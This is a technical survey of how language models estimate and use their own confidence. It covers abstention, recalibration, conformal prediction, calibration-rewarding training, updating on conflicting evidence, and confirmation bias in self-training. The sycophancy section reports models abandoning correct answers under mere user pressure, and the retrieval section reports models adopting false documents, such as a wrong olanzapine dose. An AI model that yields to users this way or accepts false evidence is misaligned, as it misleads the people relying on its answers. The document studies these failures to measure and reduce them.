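GPT-4o gained little from using its confidence to decide when to abstain. It abstained on 57% of the questions, but its accuracy rose only from 64% when it had to answer everything to 69% on the questions it chose to answer. Kumaran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90 for its token probabilities, which is hard to reconcile with such a small gain unless its decisions to abstain depended only weakly on its confidence. That AUROC is also higher than any in Kumaran's later study, which included GPT-4o and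 questions from the same source.

In the later study, the models answered, stated their confidence and then learned that they could withhold the answer. Stated confidence predicted whether they withheld the answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The difference in AUROC was typically 0.13 for confidence in words and 0.20 for percentages, compared with about 0.02 for token probabilities. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mostly reflects how ready a model is to stand by its answer.

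Such a difference could also arise if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of accuracy and the model withheld every answer below some cut-off. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted whether the model answered or withheld, but barely predicted whether it was correct. This supports his interpretation if token probabilities capture most of the model's information about its accuracy. The results from probes make that less certain.

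Models respond much less to the cost of a mistake. Wang and colleagues offered one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty of $\lambda$ points for a wrong answer. Answering then pays only if the model's confidence is at least

$$\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda},$$

which is 91% for a penalty of 10. The models went on answering almost everything, even with a penalty of 100 and an explicit instruction to use their confidence. When the researchers applied the formula to the stated confidences themselves, every model scored better. GPT-5-nano's score, averaged over penalties of 10 or more and scaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.69 to −0.004. But all ten scores were still negative, and a model that abstained on every question would have scored zero. The right rule could not make up for confidence figures that were far too high.

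These results are compatible with those of Kumaran and colleagues, who gave their models an abstain option or a numerical threshold and never asked them to work out a threshold from a penalty. The wording of the instruction also mattered in their experiments. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B abstained less than 5% of the time at most thresholds, so the researchers had to rephrase the prompt.

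The newest models still answer many questions incorrectly instead of abstaining. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, runs a factual benchmark called AA-Omniscience that adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for abstaining. On the company's current *All evaluations* list, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 was right on 68% of the questions. If its score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it was wrong on 22% and abstained on 10%. Some of those wrong answers may have been reasonable bets, because answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above one half.

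### Temperature scaling

If a model's confidence is too high across the board, the simplest repair is to shrink it. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2017, divides all the model's scores $z$ by a single number $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

$$P(\text{option } i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. Choosing $T$ requires questions with known answers that the model did not train on. Kumaran and colleagues used 1,000 questions and picked the $T$ that gave the lowest ECE. For GPT-4o, this was $T = 4.1$.

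With two options, temperature scaling divides the log-odds by $T$, so a temperature of 2 replaces the odds with their square root. Suppose a model answers 400 yes-or-no questions at four levels of confidence.

| Answers | Right | Original confidence | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 81 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 75 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 67 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

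The original confidence averages 91%, but only 78.5% of the answers are right. Rescaling lowers the average confidence to 78.5% and makes each confidence level match the accuracy of the answers at that level. It doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence, so the AUROC stays at 0.64.

Suppose a gate protects an answer from outside evidence whenever the original confidence is at least 0.90. It protects the first three groups, including 53 wrong answers. If the designer rescales the confidence and moves the threshold to 0.75 to match, the gate protects the same 300 answers, including the same 53 mistakes. Keeping the threshold at 0.90 after rescaling would protect only the first group, but raising the original threshold to 0.99 would do the same, so recalibration adds nothing to a gate with one adjustable threshold.

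Recalibration does help when the model uses its confidence in Bayes' rule or compares it with a source's reliability, as the inflated learner did in the first section. Suppose a source is right 78% of the time, and the model adopts the source's answer unless its own confidence is higher. The model never defers with its original confidence figures and gets 314 answers right, but with the rescaled figures it defers on the last two groups and can expect to get 328 right. A designer could get the same result by setting a threshold on the original figures, but would need a new threshold for every source.

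In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), GPT-4.1 made 554 placements in a shared task and got 53% of them right, but its average confidence, based on token probabilities, was 97%. A temperature of 16.5 reduced that average to 53%, while the AUROC barely changed, from 0.64 to 0.62. The ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.16. Some error remained because the confidence was still too high at some levels and too low at others, and a single temperature can't correct both. The Brier score improved from 0.44 to 0.27, which is still slightly worse than the 0.25 the model would have scored by always giving 53% as its confidence.

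Kumaran and colleagues state that temperature scaling leaves the AUROC unchanged. This is strictly true only for questions with two options. With three, scaling can reverse how two answers rank by confidence. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.88, 0.12 and 0 to one question's options, and 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045 to another's. It is more confident in the second answer, but at a temperature of 2 its confidence becomes 0.73 in the first and 0.69 in the second. Scaling never changes the model's answer to each question, though, and its effect on the ranking seems to be small in practice.

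More flexible methods can correct each level of confidence separately, but they can also make the scores too similar. *Confidence Comes from Experience* warns that some recalibration methods that learn from marked answers reach an ECE near zero by flattening the scores. The model then becomes the flat learner from the first section, which gave every answer the same confidence.

### Conformal prediction

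Temperature scaling comes with no guarantee for the next question. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed, does offer one, but for a set of answers instead of a single confidence figure. For multiple-choice questions, it works as follows:

1. Collect $n$ marked questions. For each one, compute how surprising the right answer was to the model, for instance 1 minus the probability the model gave it.
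2. Choose an acceptable error rate $\alpha$. Sort the surprise scores from low to high and take the one in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. Call it $q$.
3. For a new question, return every option with a surprise score of at most $q$.

With 99 marked questions and an error rate of 10%, $q$ is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the method returns every option that the model gives a probability of at least 0.15. The returned set contains the right answer with at least 90% probability.

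The proof assumes only that the new question is exchangeable with the marked ones, meaning that all orderings of the 100 questions are equally probable. The new question's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90 (ties do not weaken this bound). This holds however badly calibrated the model is, but a model with poor discrimination needs larger sets to meet the guarantee, and these often do not settle the question.

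The 90% is an average over all questions. The set could contain the right answer 95% of the time for the easiest four-fifths of the questions and only 70% of the time for the rest. This matters for a gate because the natural rule is to keep an answer when it is the only one in the set. Suppose that on half the questions the model is very confident and the set has one answer, which is right 82% of the time. On the other half, the model is completely uncertain and the set contains every option. The sets then contain the right answer 91% of the time overall, which satisfies the 90% guarantee, but the answers the gate keeps are right only 82% of the time.

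### Training that rewards calibrated confidence

A third approach trains the model to state better confidence figures, whereas the first two leave the model unchanged. Developers commonly train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, by giving them a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and a wrong guess gets no less than admitting ignorance.

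Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty for misplaced confidence. If the model states a confidence of $q$ and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2.$$

Suppose the answer has a probability $p$ of being right. The expected reward is highest when $q = p$, and it then equals

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2.$$

This increases with $p$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. Both terms are necessary. With the penalty alone, the model could score perfectly by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. The logarithmic penalty, another common choice, has a similar problem even when combined with the reward for being right. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with a confidence of 0.5, would earn 0.5 − 0.69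 = −0.19 on average, while an answer certain to be wrong, stated with a confidence of 0, would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The table also shows the trained models' results on six other datasets.

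| Model | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other datasets: ECE | Other datasets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward for calibration too | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained with the calibration reward was only slightly less accurate on HotpotQA than the model trained only for right answers (62.1% compared with 63.0%). Unlike rescaling, the reward also improved discrimination, because it changed the confidence in individual answers. Some of this information was already in the token probabilities of the model trained only for right answers, which had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA despite an ECE of 0.36. That model had usually settled on an answer while reasoning, so its probability for the answer was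 too high when it wrote the answer down. Rescaling those probabilities might have worked about as well as the calibration reward on HotpotQA, but their AUROC on the other datasets was only 0.60.

The model also learned to write a short analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Without that analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09 instead of 0.03. Asking the ordinary model for the same analysis reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends this idea by also using confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

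The mathematical guarantee shows which behaviour would earn the most reward, but training may not produce that behaviour, and the guarantee doesn't cover questions unlike those in training. The method also needs many questions with answers that a program can check.

### New kinds of question

All these repairs depend on marked examples, so they can fail when the questions change. In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, the calibrated model's ECE was seven times as high on the other datasets as on HotpotQA, though still lower than the untrained model's on those datasets. Training only for right answers improved calibration on HotpotQA but worsened it on the other datasets. They also found that even the calibrated model could be highly confident of two incompatible answers to the same question.

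Probes also generalize poorly between different kinds of task. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of ten datasets and tested it on the others. Most probes seemed to transfer, but they rarely did better than the model's token scores, which need no training. When they did, it was mainly between tasks that use similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. A probe that is excellent at spotting arithmetic errors may therefore be of little use for history.

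A model's discrimination, its ability to separate true claims from false ones, can weaken in another language even when calibration improves. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) estimates confidence in a claim by comparing the probability of its wording on the assumption that the claim is true with the probability on the assumption that it is false. Errors common to both probabilities cancel, which substantially improved calibration. But in languages with little training text, every method tested had poor discrimination, so good calibration was of limited use.

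Conformal prediction loses its guarantee too, because questions from a new subject are not exchangeable with the old ones. Temperature scaling cannot adapt without new marked answers. If the model from the worked example moves to a harder subject, where it is right 15 points less often at each level of confidence, its rescaled figures will be 15 points too high. With the 78% source, it will still keep its own answers in the first two groups, although these are now right only 76% and 66% of the time. It can then expect 298 right answers out of 400, compared with 254 if it used its original confidence and 312 if it always accepted the source's answer.

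## What do language models do with evidence against their answers?

A model may have accurate estimates of how often it is right and how often a source is right, but it still has to combine them. Experiments show that language models often do this badly. They sometimes reject good evidence and keep a wrong answer, and sometimes accept bad evidence and replace a right answer with a wrong one. A test has to include both true and false documents. Otherwise a model can get full marks by ignoring every document, if all are false, or by accepting every document, if all are true.

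### Advice with a stated accuracy

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, on two-option questions about the latitudes of cities. After Gemma answered, a second prompt reported another language model's answer and its stated accuracy, from 50% to 100%. The researchers had invented this other model, and they made its answer agree with Gemma's, contradict it or stay blank, regardless of which option was correct.

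They also showed Gemma its own earlier answer in half the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the other half. Gemma's only record of the earlier turn was the text in its context, so the replacement erased its memory of having answered, which experimenters cannot do to a person. The researchers estimated Gemma's confidence from its token probabilities after temperature scaling, and asked 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions.

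Gemma switched answers 85.0% of the time when its earlier answer was hidden and the advice contradicted that answer. An ideal agent would switch only if the adviser's accuracy was higher than the agent's confidence in its own answer. The table compares this rule with the confidence at which Gemma was equally likely to switch or stay.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal switching point | Gemma's switching point |
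|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The first row is the clearest case of accepting bad evidence. Gemma was told in the prompt that 50% was chance, so the advice was worthless, but it still gave up most of the answers it held with less than 77% confidence. It treated advice that was 50% accurate as if it were 77% accurate. Gemma behaved much like a hard gate with a misplaced threshold, changing abruptly around each switching point from nearly always switching below it to mostly keeping its answer above it.

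The model's confidence also changed too much. Contrary advice changed it, on average, 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule, while agreeing advice changed it only 1.1 times as much. This is the opposite of the confirmation bias in the earlier simulations.

### The effect of seeing one's own answer

Gemma switched answers much less often when it could see its earlier answer. Its switch rate fell from 85.0% to 39.2% after contrary advice, and from 32.5% to 13.1% across all kinds of advice. Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 0.21, although Gemma learned nothing new about the city.

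Kumaran and colleagues tested three explanations:

- Gemma might simply copy the answer it sees. They asked it which of two numbers was even and replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. It changed that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when it saw its real answer, so it was still reading the question.
- Text in the prompt might outweigh knowledge from training. They invented cities and listed all the latitudes in the prompt, so that both the answer and the facts were there. Gemma still switched less when it saw its answer (17.2% compared with 33.2%).
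- Any earlier answer might have the same effect. They told Gemma that the answer came from another model, and the effect vanished. It switched 33.2% of the time when it saw the answer and 31.3% when it didn't.

The third result suggests that the bias depends on the answer being the model's own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a similar "ownership bias" in six open models, which were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking how confident it was made the models much less overconfident, without retraining.

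Hiding or disowning the earlier answer is only a partial remedy, because Gemma has two biases that partly cancel. Seeing its own answer raises its confidence, and giving contrary advice too much weight lowers it. For example, the 90% agent's confidence should fall by 0.21, to 0.69, after one contrary report from the 80% source. When Gemma could see its answer, it gave contrary advice about twice the proper weight, which would lower its confidence by 0.42, to 0.48. Adding the 0.21 for seeing the answer brings it back to 0.69. The exact match is a coincidence of averages, but the biases also partly cancelled in the measurements. After contrary advice, Gemma's confidence was on average 0.09 above the ideal when it saw its answer and 0.30 below when it didn't. Someone who tested Gemma only with its answer visible might conclude that it updates quite well.

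GPT-4o, o1-preview and Gemma 3 27B also favoured answers they could see. The models whose token probabilities were available also gave too much weight to contrary advice. A small DeepSeek model didn't follow the advice at all.

This design can detect both errors, but only relative to the accuracy the researchers stated. It can't show how many right answers were lost or wrong answers corrected, because the advice was unrelated to the truth. The switching points also apply only to confidence measured from token probabilities. Kumaran later found that stated confidence reflects how ready a model is to commit to an answer more than whether the answer is correct, so a gate that uses stated confidence may switch at quite different points.

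### Memory against documents

Many systems search for documents and put them in the prompt before the model answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested what happens when a document contradicts what the model learned in training. They collected 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and place names, each with a document that contained the answer. They then altered the answer in the document, sometimes slightly and sometimes absurdly.

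The test measures both errors, because sometimes only the model was right and sometimes only the document was. The table shows how often each model made the wrong choice in each case. The models sometimes gave a third answer, which counts in neither column.

| Model (2024 versions) | Accepted the document when only the model was right | Kept its answer when only the document was right |
|---|---|---|
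| Claude Opus | 31% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 7% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 6% |

Accepting bad evidence was by far the more common error. On all six subjects, a model was more likely to adopt the document's answer when its own answer had a lower token probability. The models also resisted implausible claims. GPT-4o answered that the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation was 20 mg, when the correct figure was 30 mg. It accepted documents that gave 30 mg and 45 mg but kept its own answer when the document gave 300 mg. Judging plausibility did not protect it from the 45 mg error, which a reader is also less likely to notice.

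Whether a model should resist documents more depends on how often the documents are right. Suppose the model and the document disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the document is right in a share $d$ of these conflicts. At the rates above, Claude Opus gives the right answer with probability

$$0.901\,d + 0.585\,(1-d).$$

Always copying the document is right with probability $d$, which is higher than the accuracy of Claude Opus, the best model in the test, once $d$ is above about 0.86. If the document is right in 95% of conflicts, copying it gets 95% and Claude Opus gets 89%. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) proposes making trust in the document an explicit prior instead of always favouring one side. It also attaches a learned confidence to each fact the model states and keeps both sources in the answer.

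Results vary widely between experiments. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts a 2021 study, in which models kept their own answer 47% of the time after researchers swapped a name in a passage, with a 2024 study, in which models followed fluent false passages 96% of the time. It attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. A passage written around a false claim is coherent, while one with only a name swapped may not be.

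Newer models still have this problem. The same paper cites a test of GPT-5.2 on tasks that required the model's own knowledge. Accuracy was normally 89.2%, but fell to 33.7% when the prompt contained plausible conflicting text. This drop shows that the model accepts bad evidence, but not how often it would reject a true correction.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) provides some evidence of that error too. Models were harder to persuade about facts that change over time or are in dispute than about stable facts, and this distinction predicted resistance better than a fact's popularity did. Models should be easier to persuade about facts that change over time. A recent document should count for more on who holds an office than on where someone was born, because a model's memory of the officeholder goes out of date and its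 memory of the birthplace doesn't.

A system that compares a document with the model's own answer should get that answer before the model reads the document. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) asks for the model's own answer while the document is visible, and acknowledges that this answer may differ from the one the model would have given without the document. If the document has already changed the answer, the comparison may find no conflict.

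### Telling pressure from evidence

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to change its answers to agree with the user, whatever the evidence. Training models to stand firm may reduce sycophancy, but it could also teach them to ignore justified corrections. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured the two effects separately in four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

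Each model first answered questions from four datasets, covering common misconceptions, obscure facts, fact-checking and arithmetic reasoning. When a model answered correctly, the user named a wrong answer and asked, "Are you sure?" When it answered incorrectly, it received a reference note that supported the right answer. A variant presented the same note as the user's own opinion. The table gives averages over the four datasets.

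| Model | Right answers given up under pressure | Wrong answers corrected by the note | Wrong answers corrected by the note as user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

All four models often made both errors. They were also less likely to learn from a note when it came from the user, even though three of them gave up about half or more of their right answers when a user merely objected.

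Ma and colleagues then trained the models on pairs of replies, teaching them to prefer the reply that kept a right answer under pressure. In three of the models, this reduced yielding on all four datasets, but it also reduced justified updating in nine of those twelve combinations of model and dataset. The worst case was Llama 3.1 8B on fact-checking, where yielding fell by 33 percentage points and corrections from the reference note fell by 54. In Qwen3 8B, which had yielded least before training, yielding increased on all four datasets.

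The count of nine includes some small losses, such as drops of less than 3 points for Gemma on the misconceptions dataset. The trade-off also did not always occur. On obscure facts, the same training cut Llama 3.1 8B's yielding by 42 points and increased its justified corrections by about 10 points. Training for both goals worked better than training for firmness alone, but it failed to improve both on 7 of the 16 combinations.

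Ma and colleagues found that the neurons and other network components behind yielding overlapped substantially with those behind justified updating, which may be part of the explanation. Adjusting the network's activity to separate the two behaviours brought only modest gains, which varied between models.

The experiment detects both errors but has two important gaps. First, the notes always supported the truth, so a model that believed every note would get a perfect score for justified updating. ClashEval would catch such a model because it includes false documents. Second, the users in the pressure condition were always wrong, so every concession looks like a mistake, even though a user's opinion can be evidence. Llama 3.1 8B was right on only 51% of the questions before any feedback, so it would often have good reason to defer to a user who is right 80% of the time.

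### The same answer with different weight

So far, the evidence has either changed a model's answer or left it alone. Two models can also give the same answer now and respond very differently to what they learn next. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, study this with coins of unknown bias. An observer who starts with no view and sees $k$ heads in $n$ tosses should expect heads next with probability

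$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

An observer who has seen 1 head in 2 coin tosses and another who has seen 20 heads in 40 both estimate the probability of heads as 0.50. If 12 of the next 16 tosses are heads, then under a uniform prior the first should move to 14/20, or 0.70. The second should move only to 33/58, or 0.57, because that observer's estimate had more evidence behind it.

To measure this in a model, the researchers gave it old evidence with a share $\pi$ of heads, then $m$ new tosses with a share $\kappa$ of heads. They fitted its new estimate as a weighted sum of the two, with a coefficient $a$ on the old share and $S$ on the new one. The old belief is then worth

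$$w = m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

new tosses. For an ideal observer, this equals the number of old tosses. A lower value means the model gives up its belief too easily, and a higher value means it holds on too firmly.

Li and colleagues tested nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They showed the models the same 64 coin tosses either as a full record of heads and tails or as a summary of the counts. Both should have carried the weight of 64 tosses. The record carried the weight of 20 to 53 tosses, depending on the model and the wording of the question, and the summary carried the weight of 9 to 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

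These errors can be large. Suppose a model has seen 32 heads in 64 tosses and then sees 12 heads in 16. Its estimate of the chance of heads should move from 0.50 to 0.55. If the model gives its old estimate the weight of only 9 tosses, the new estimate is about 0.66, and if it gives it the weight of 151, the new estimate is about 0.52. When the researchers selected cases where the record and the summary had led to nearly the same estimate, the same 16 new tosses moved the two estimates by clearly different amounts in five of the six models tested this way. The estimate based on the summary moved further in four of those models, and the estimate based on the record moved further in the other.

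The models also had trouble with sources of known accuracy. Li and colleagues gave them a claim about a coin's probability of heads from a source whose past reports had been accurate 95% or 55% of the time. A good reasoner would discount the claim from the start and then drop it once the tosses contradicted it. Only one of the six models tested, Qwen3-32B, did both.

Li and colleagues think the models keep an answer without keeping track of the evidence behind it, and re-estimate that evidence's weight each time from the text in their context. Results from three of the models support this especially well. When these models reasoned in writing before answering, they wrote down the old counts and added the new ones, and they gave the 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67 whether the tosses appeared as a record or a summary. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms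 a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record.

This matters for agents that replace old conversations with short notes. A note can preserve the agent's current answer but make that answer much easier or harder to correct. Recording the number of observations in the note may not prevent this, because several models ignored or exaggerated the number they read. The experiment has an exact benchmark, so it can detect both too much and too little resistance to new evidence. However, all its new tosses were genuine, so it didn't test how the models handle false observations.

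### Revising forecasts after news

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, used human forecasters as the benchmark because the correct update after a news article can't be calculated as it can after a coin toss. They took yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events and revise their forecasts, and paired them with news items to make 1,613 cases. The models forecast each event before and after reading the news, and the researchers compared the change in each model's forecast with the change in the crowd's.

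The researchers tested three small reasoning models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and three ordinary models of the same sizes. When forecasts were based on the models' stated confidence, they moved in the same direction as the crowd's in only 22% to 35% of cases. On average, they were further from the crowd's forecasts after the news than before. The reasoning models did better when asked whether the news should raise the forecast, lower it or leave it unchanged, and the best of them matched the crowd 49% of the time. Giving that model all the earlier news as well reduced this to 44%.

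Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models respond too little to evidence. Their measures of the size of the change support this only weakly, because they penalize moves that are too large in the same way as moves that are too small. The better evidence is that the two larger reasoning models tended to answer "unchanged" when asked directly about a single item. The scale for stated confidence also had only ten steps, so the smallest change a model could report was about 10 percentage points. If the crowd moved by 2 points, a model that sensibly stayed at the same step would count as wrong.

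In principle, this design can detect both errors. A model may be rejecting good evidence if it keeps its forecast when the crowd's forecast changes, and accepting bad evidence if it changes its forecast when the crowd's stays the same. But the researchers chose each article by its similarity to a forecaster's comment, and the crowd may have changed its forecast for reasons unrelated to the article.

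### Weighing scientific results

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) checked updates against real outcomes and found the opposite problem. They built 96,000 biological hypotheses from published data, for example that a certain drug reduces the activity of a particular gene in one type of cancer cell. They showed a model up to 16 related experimental results and asked for the probability that the hypothesis was true. They hid the result of the direct test from the model and used it as the correct answer.

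Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked true hypotheses above false ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.74. But their Brier scores were not significantly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Their probabilities were generally too low, perhaps partly because they weren't told that the researchers had made half the hypotheses true. Telling them to start from 50% improved their calibration modestly but made their rankings worse.

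Igoe and colleagues separated the model's handling of evidence from its starting point by measuring how much each result changed the model's log odds. They then compared these changes with how often the hypotheses were true, among cases with similar starting probabilities. The slope of this relationship, $\beta$, is 1 if the updates are the right size on average and below 1 if they are too large.

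Every model had a slope below 1. The open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, answering without reasoning, had the lowest at 0.13, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were higher. At a slope of 0.13, a result that multiplies the model's odds by 10 should, on average, have multiplied them by only $10^{0.13}$, or 1.35. In percentages, a model that jumps from 50% to 91% should have moved to only 57%.

This slope plays the same role as the weight $\lambda$ in a soft gate. Multiplying each change in log-odds by 0.13 would correct the average size of Qwen3's updates. This discount doesn't count the prior twice, because it applies equally to results that agree and disagree with the model.

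The other error, rejecting good evidence, can also occur with a low slope. If a model ignored strong results and reacted to irrelevant ones, its updates would have little connection with the truth, so its slope would be low. The comparison with expert judgements of relevance suggests that models do this to some extent. On the drug data, every model gave too little weight to results from different drugs that work in the same way, and Claude Opus 5 gave more weight to broad summaries than to specific measurements.

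Igoe and colleagues also trained Qwen3 with a reward based on the Brier score. The version that answered without reasoning reached a slope of 0.89, the only slope statistically compatible with 1. Training also made its updates more consistent. When a model is given one supporting and one refuting result, their combined effect on its odds should equal the product of their separate effects. The untrained model's combined effect was off by a factor of nearly 6, and the trained model's by a factor of less than 1.3.

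Another trained version, which produced its probability directly instead of writing it out, had the best Brier score (0.177) and AUROC (0.82). But its slope was only 0.41, and it was the trained version most affected by the order of the results. A designer who chose between these models by forecast accuracy would pick the one that overreacts more to each new result.

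## What happens when a learner selects its training data by its own confidence?

When a network chooses its own training examples, each mistake also changes the confidence it uses to select later examples. This is an old problem in image recognition, where labels are expensive and unlabelled pictures are almost free. It now also affects language models that train on their own answers and agents that save their past work as examples.

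### One round of self-training

Self-training is the simplest way to learn from unlabelled data:

1. Train a network on the labelled examples.
2. Use it to predict labels for the unlabelled examples.
3. Keep the predictions with a confidence above some threshold, such as 0.95, as pseudo-labels.
4. Train the network on the labelled and pseudo-labelled examples together.
5. Return to step 2.

Suppose a network accepts 1,000 pseudo-labels in one round with an average confidence of 0.97, but only 85% of them are right. If its confidence were calibrated, about 30 would be wrong. Instead, 150 errors enter the training data, five times as many as the designer expected.

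The network trains on these errors as it does on correct labels. The usual training loss for an example is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the label. Reducing the loss pushes up the label's score by an amount proportional to $1-p$. This push is small at $p = 0.97$, but it always raises the score and stops only when $p$ reaches 1. After training, the network might be 99% sure of the same 150 mistakes, and similar pictures that fell just short of the threshold may now pass it.

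If the 150 errors were random, the 850 correct labels would mostly outweigh them. But a network's errors often share a cause. Suppose every wolf in the labelled photos stands in snow, and the network has learned to treat snow as a sign of a wolf. It will confidently label huskies in snow as wolves, and these pseudo-labels will all support the rule that produced them.

A pseudo-label adds no new evidence about what its photo shows, because the network produced the label from that photo and what it had already learned. Treating the label as certain counts the same evidence twice. If the training target were the network's exact prediction, such as 97% wolf and 3% husky, the example would not change the network's weights. Self-training can still help because the photos contain information. For example, a network that recognizes horses by their heads can correctly label photos of whole horses,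 then learn from those photos what the rest of a horse looks like.

Recalibration on marked examples would reveal the 85%, but it wouldn't help a threshold separate the errors from the correct labels.

### Confirmation bias in image classifiers

Machine-learning researchers use the term confirmation bias for a network's tendency to fit its own wrong pseudo-labels. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, measured it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos in ten classes. They labelled 500 or 4,000 of the training photos and used the network's predictions as pseudo-labels for the rest, with no confidence threshold. The target for each of these photos was the network's full set of class probabilities from the previous pass through the data, and an extra loss term pushed each prediction towards a single class.

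The table shows the error rates on separate photos.

| Training method | 500 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labelling | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| With at least 16 labelled photos in each batch of 100 | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| With blended photos | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| With both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

With 500 labelled photos, an ordinary batch of 100 photos contains only about one with a label, so the network trains mostly on its own predictions. Mixup blends two photos and their labels in the same proportions, which discourages extreme confidence. Without remedies such as mixup, the network became much more confident in its wrong predictions as training went on.

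Training on the labelled photos alone gave error rates of 43.6% with 500 labels and 19.3% with 4,000. These figures come from a different set of test photos and slightly different training settings, but the gaps are large, so plain pseudo-labelling seems to have helped the network that started with 4,000 labels and hurt the one that started with 500. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) also found that confirmation bias gets worse with fewer labels. Grouping similar images to supply better pseudo-labels early in training improved the final results.

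How well the remedies work also depends on the network. With both remedies and 500 labels, a different architecture still had an error rate of 29.5%. Randomly switching off 10% of its units during training lowered the error rate to 14.1%, but switching off 30% resulted in 30.6%.

Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020) popularized a confidence threshold in *FixMatch*. Their network predicts a label for a lightly altered copy of an image, such as a mirror image. If the network's confidence is at least 0.95, it is trained to give the same label to a heavily distorted copy. The network is usually less sure about the distorted copy, so it has something to learn. FixMatch reached about 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with only four labelled images per class. But a confident mistake still passes the threshold, and the network learns to repeat it on the distorted copy.

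Later methods changed the criteria for accepting pseudo-labels. Rizve, Duarte and colleagues (2021), in *In Defense of Pseudo-Labeling*, blamed many wrong pseudo-labels on poor calibration. They ran each image through the network several times with random units switched off, and kept a label only if the confidence was high and varied little between runs. This uncertainty-aware selection filters out unstable predictions, but if a network has firmly learned the snow rule, its wrong labels will pass both tests. *FlexMatch* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) lowered the threshold for classes that are hard for the network to learn, because a fixed threshold admits few examples of them.

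### Small-loss selection and co-teaching

In other datasets, every example has a label, but some of the labels are wrong. Small-loss selection keeps the examples with the lowest training loss. A label to which the network assigns a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.11, and one to which it assigns 1% has a loss of 4.6. The gate therefore accepts labels that match the network's existing predictions, which is belief-based trust applied to whoever supplied the labels.

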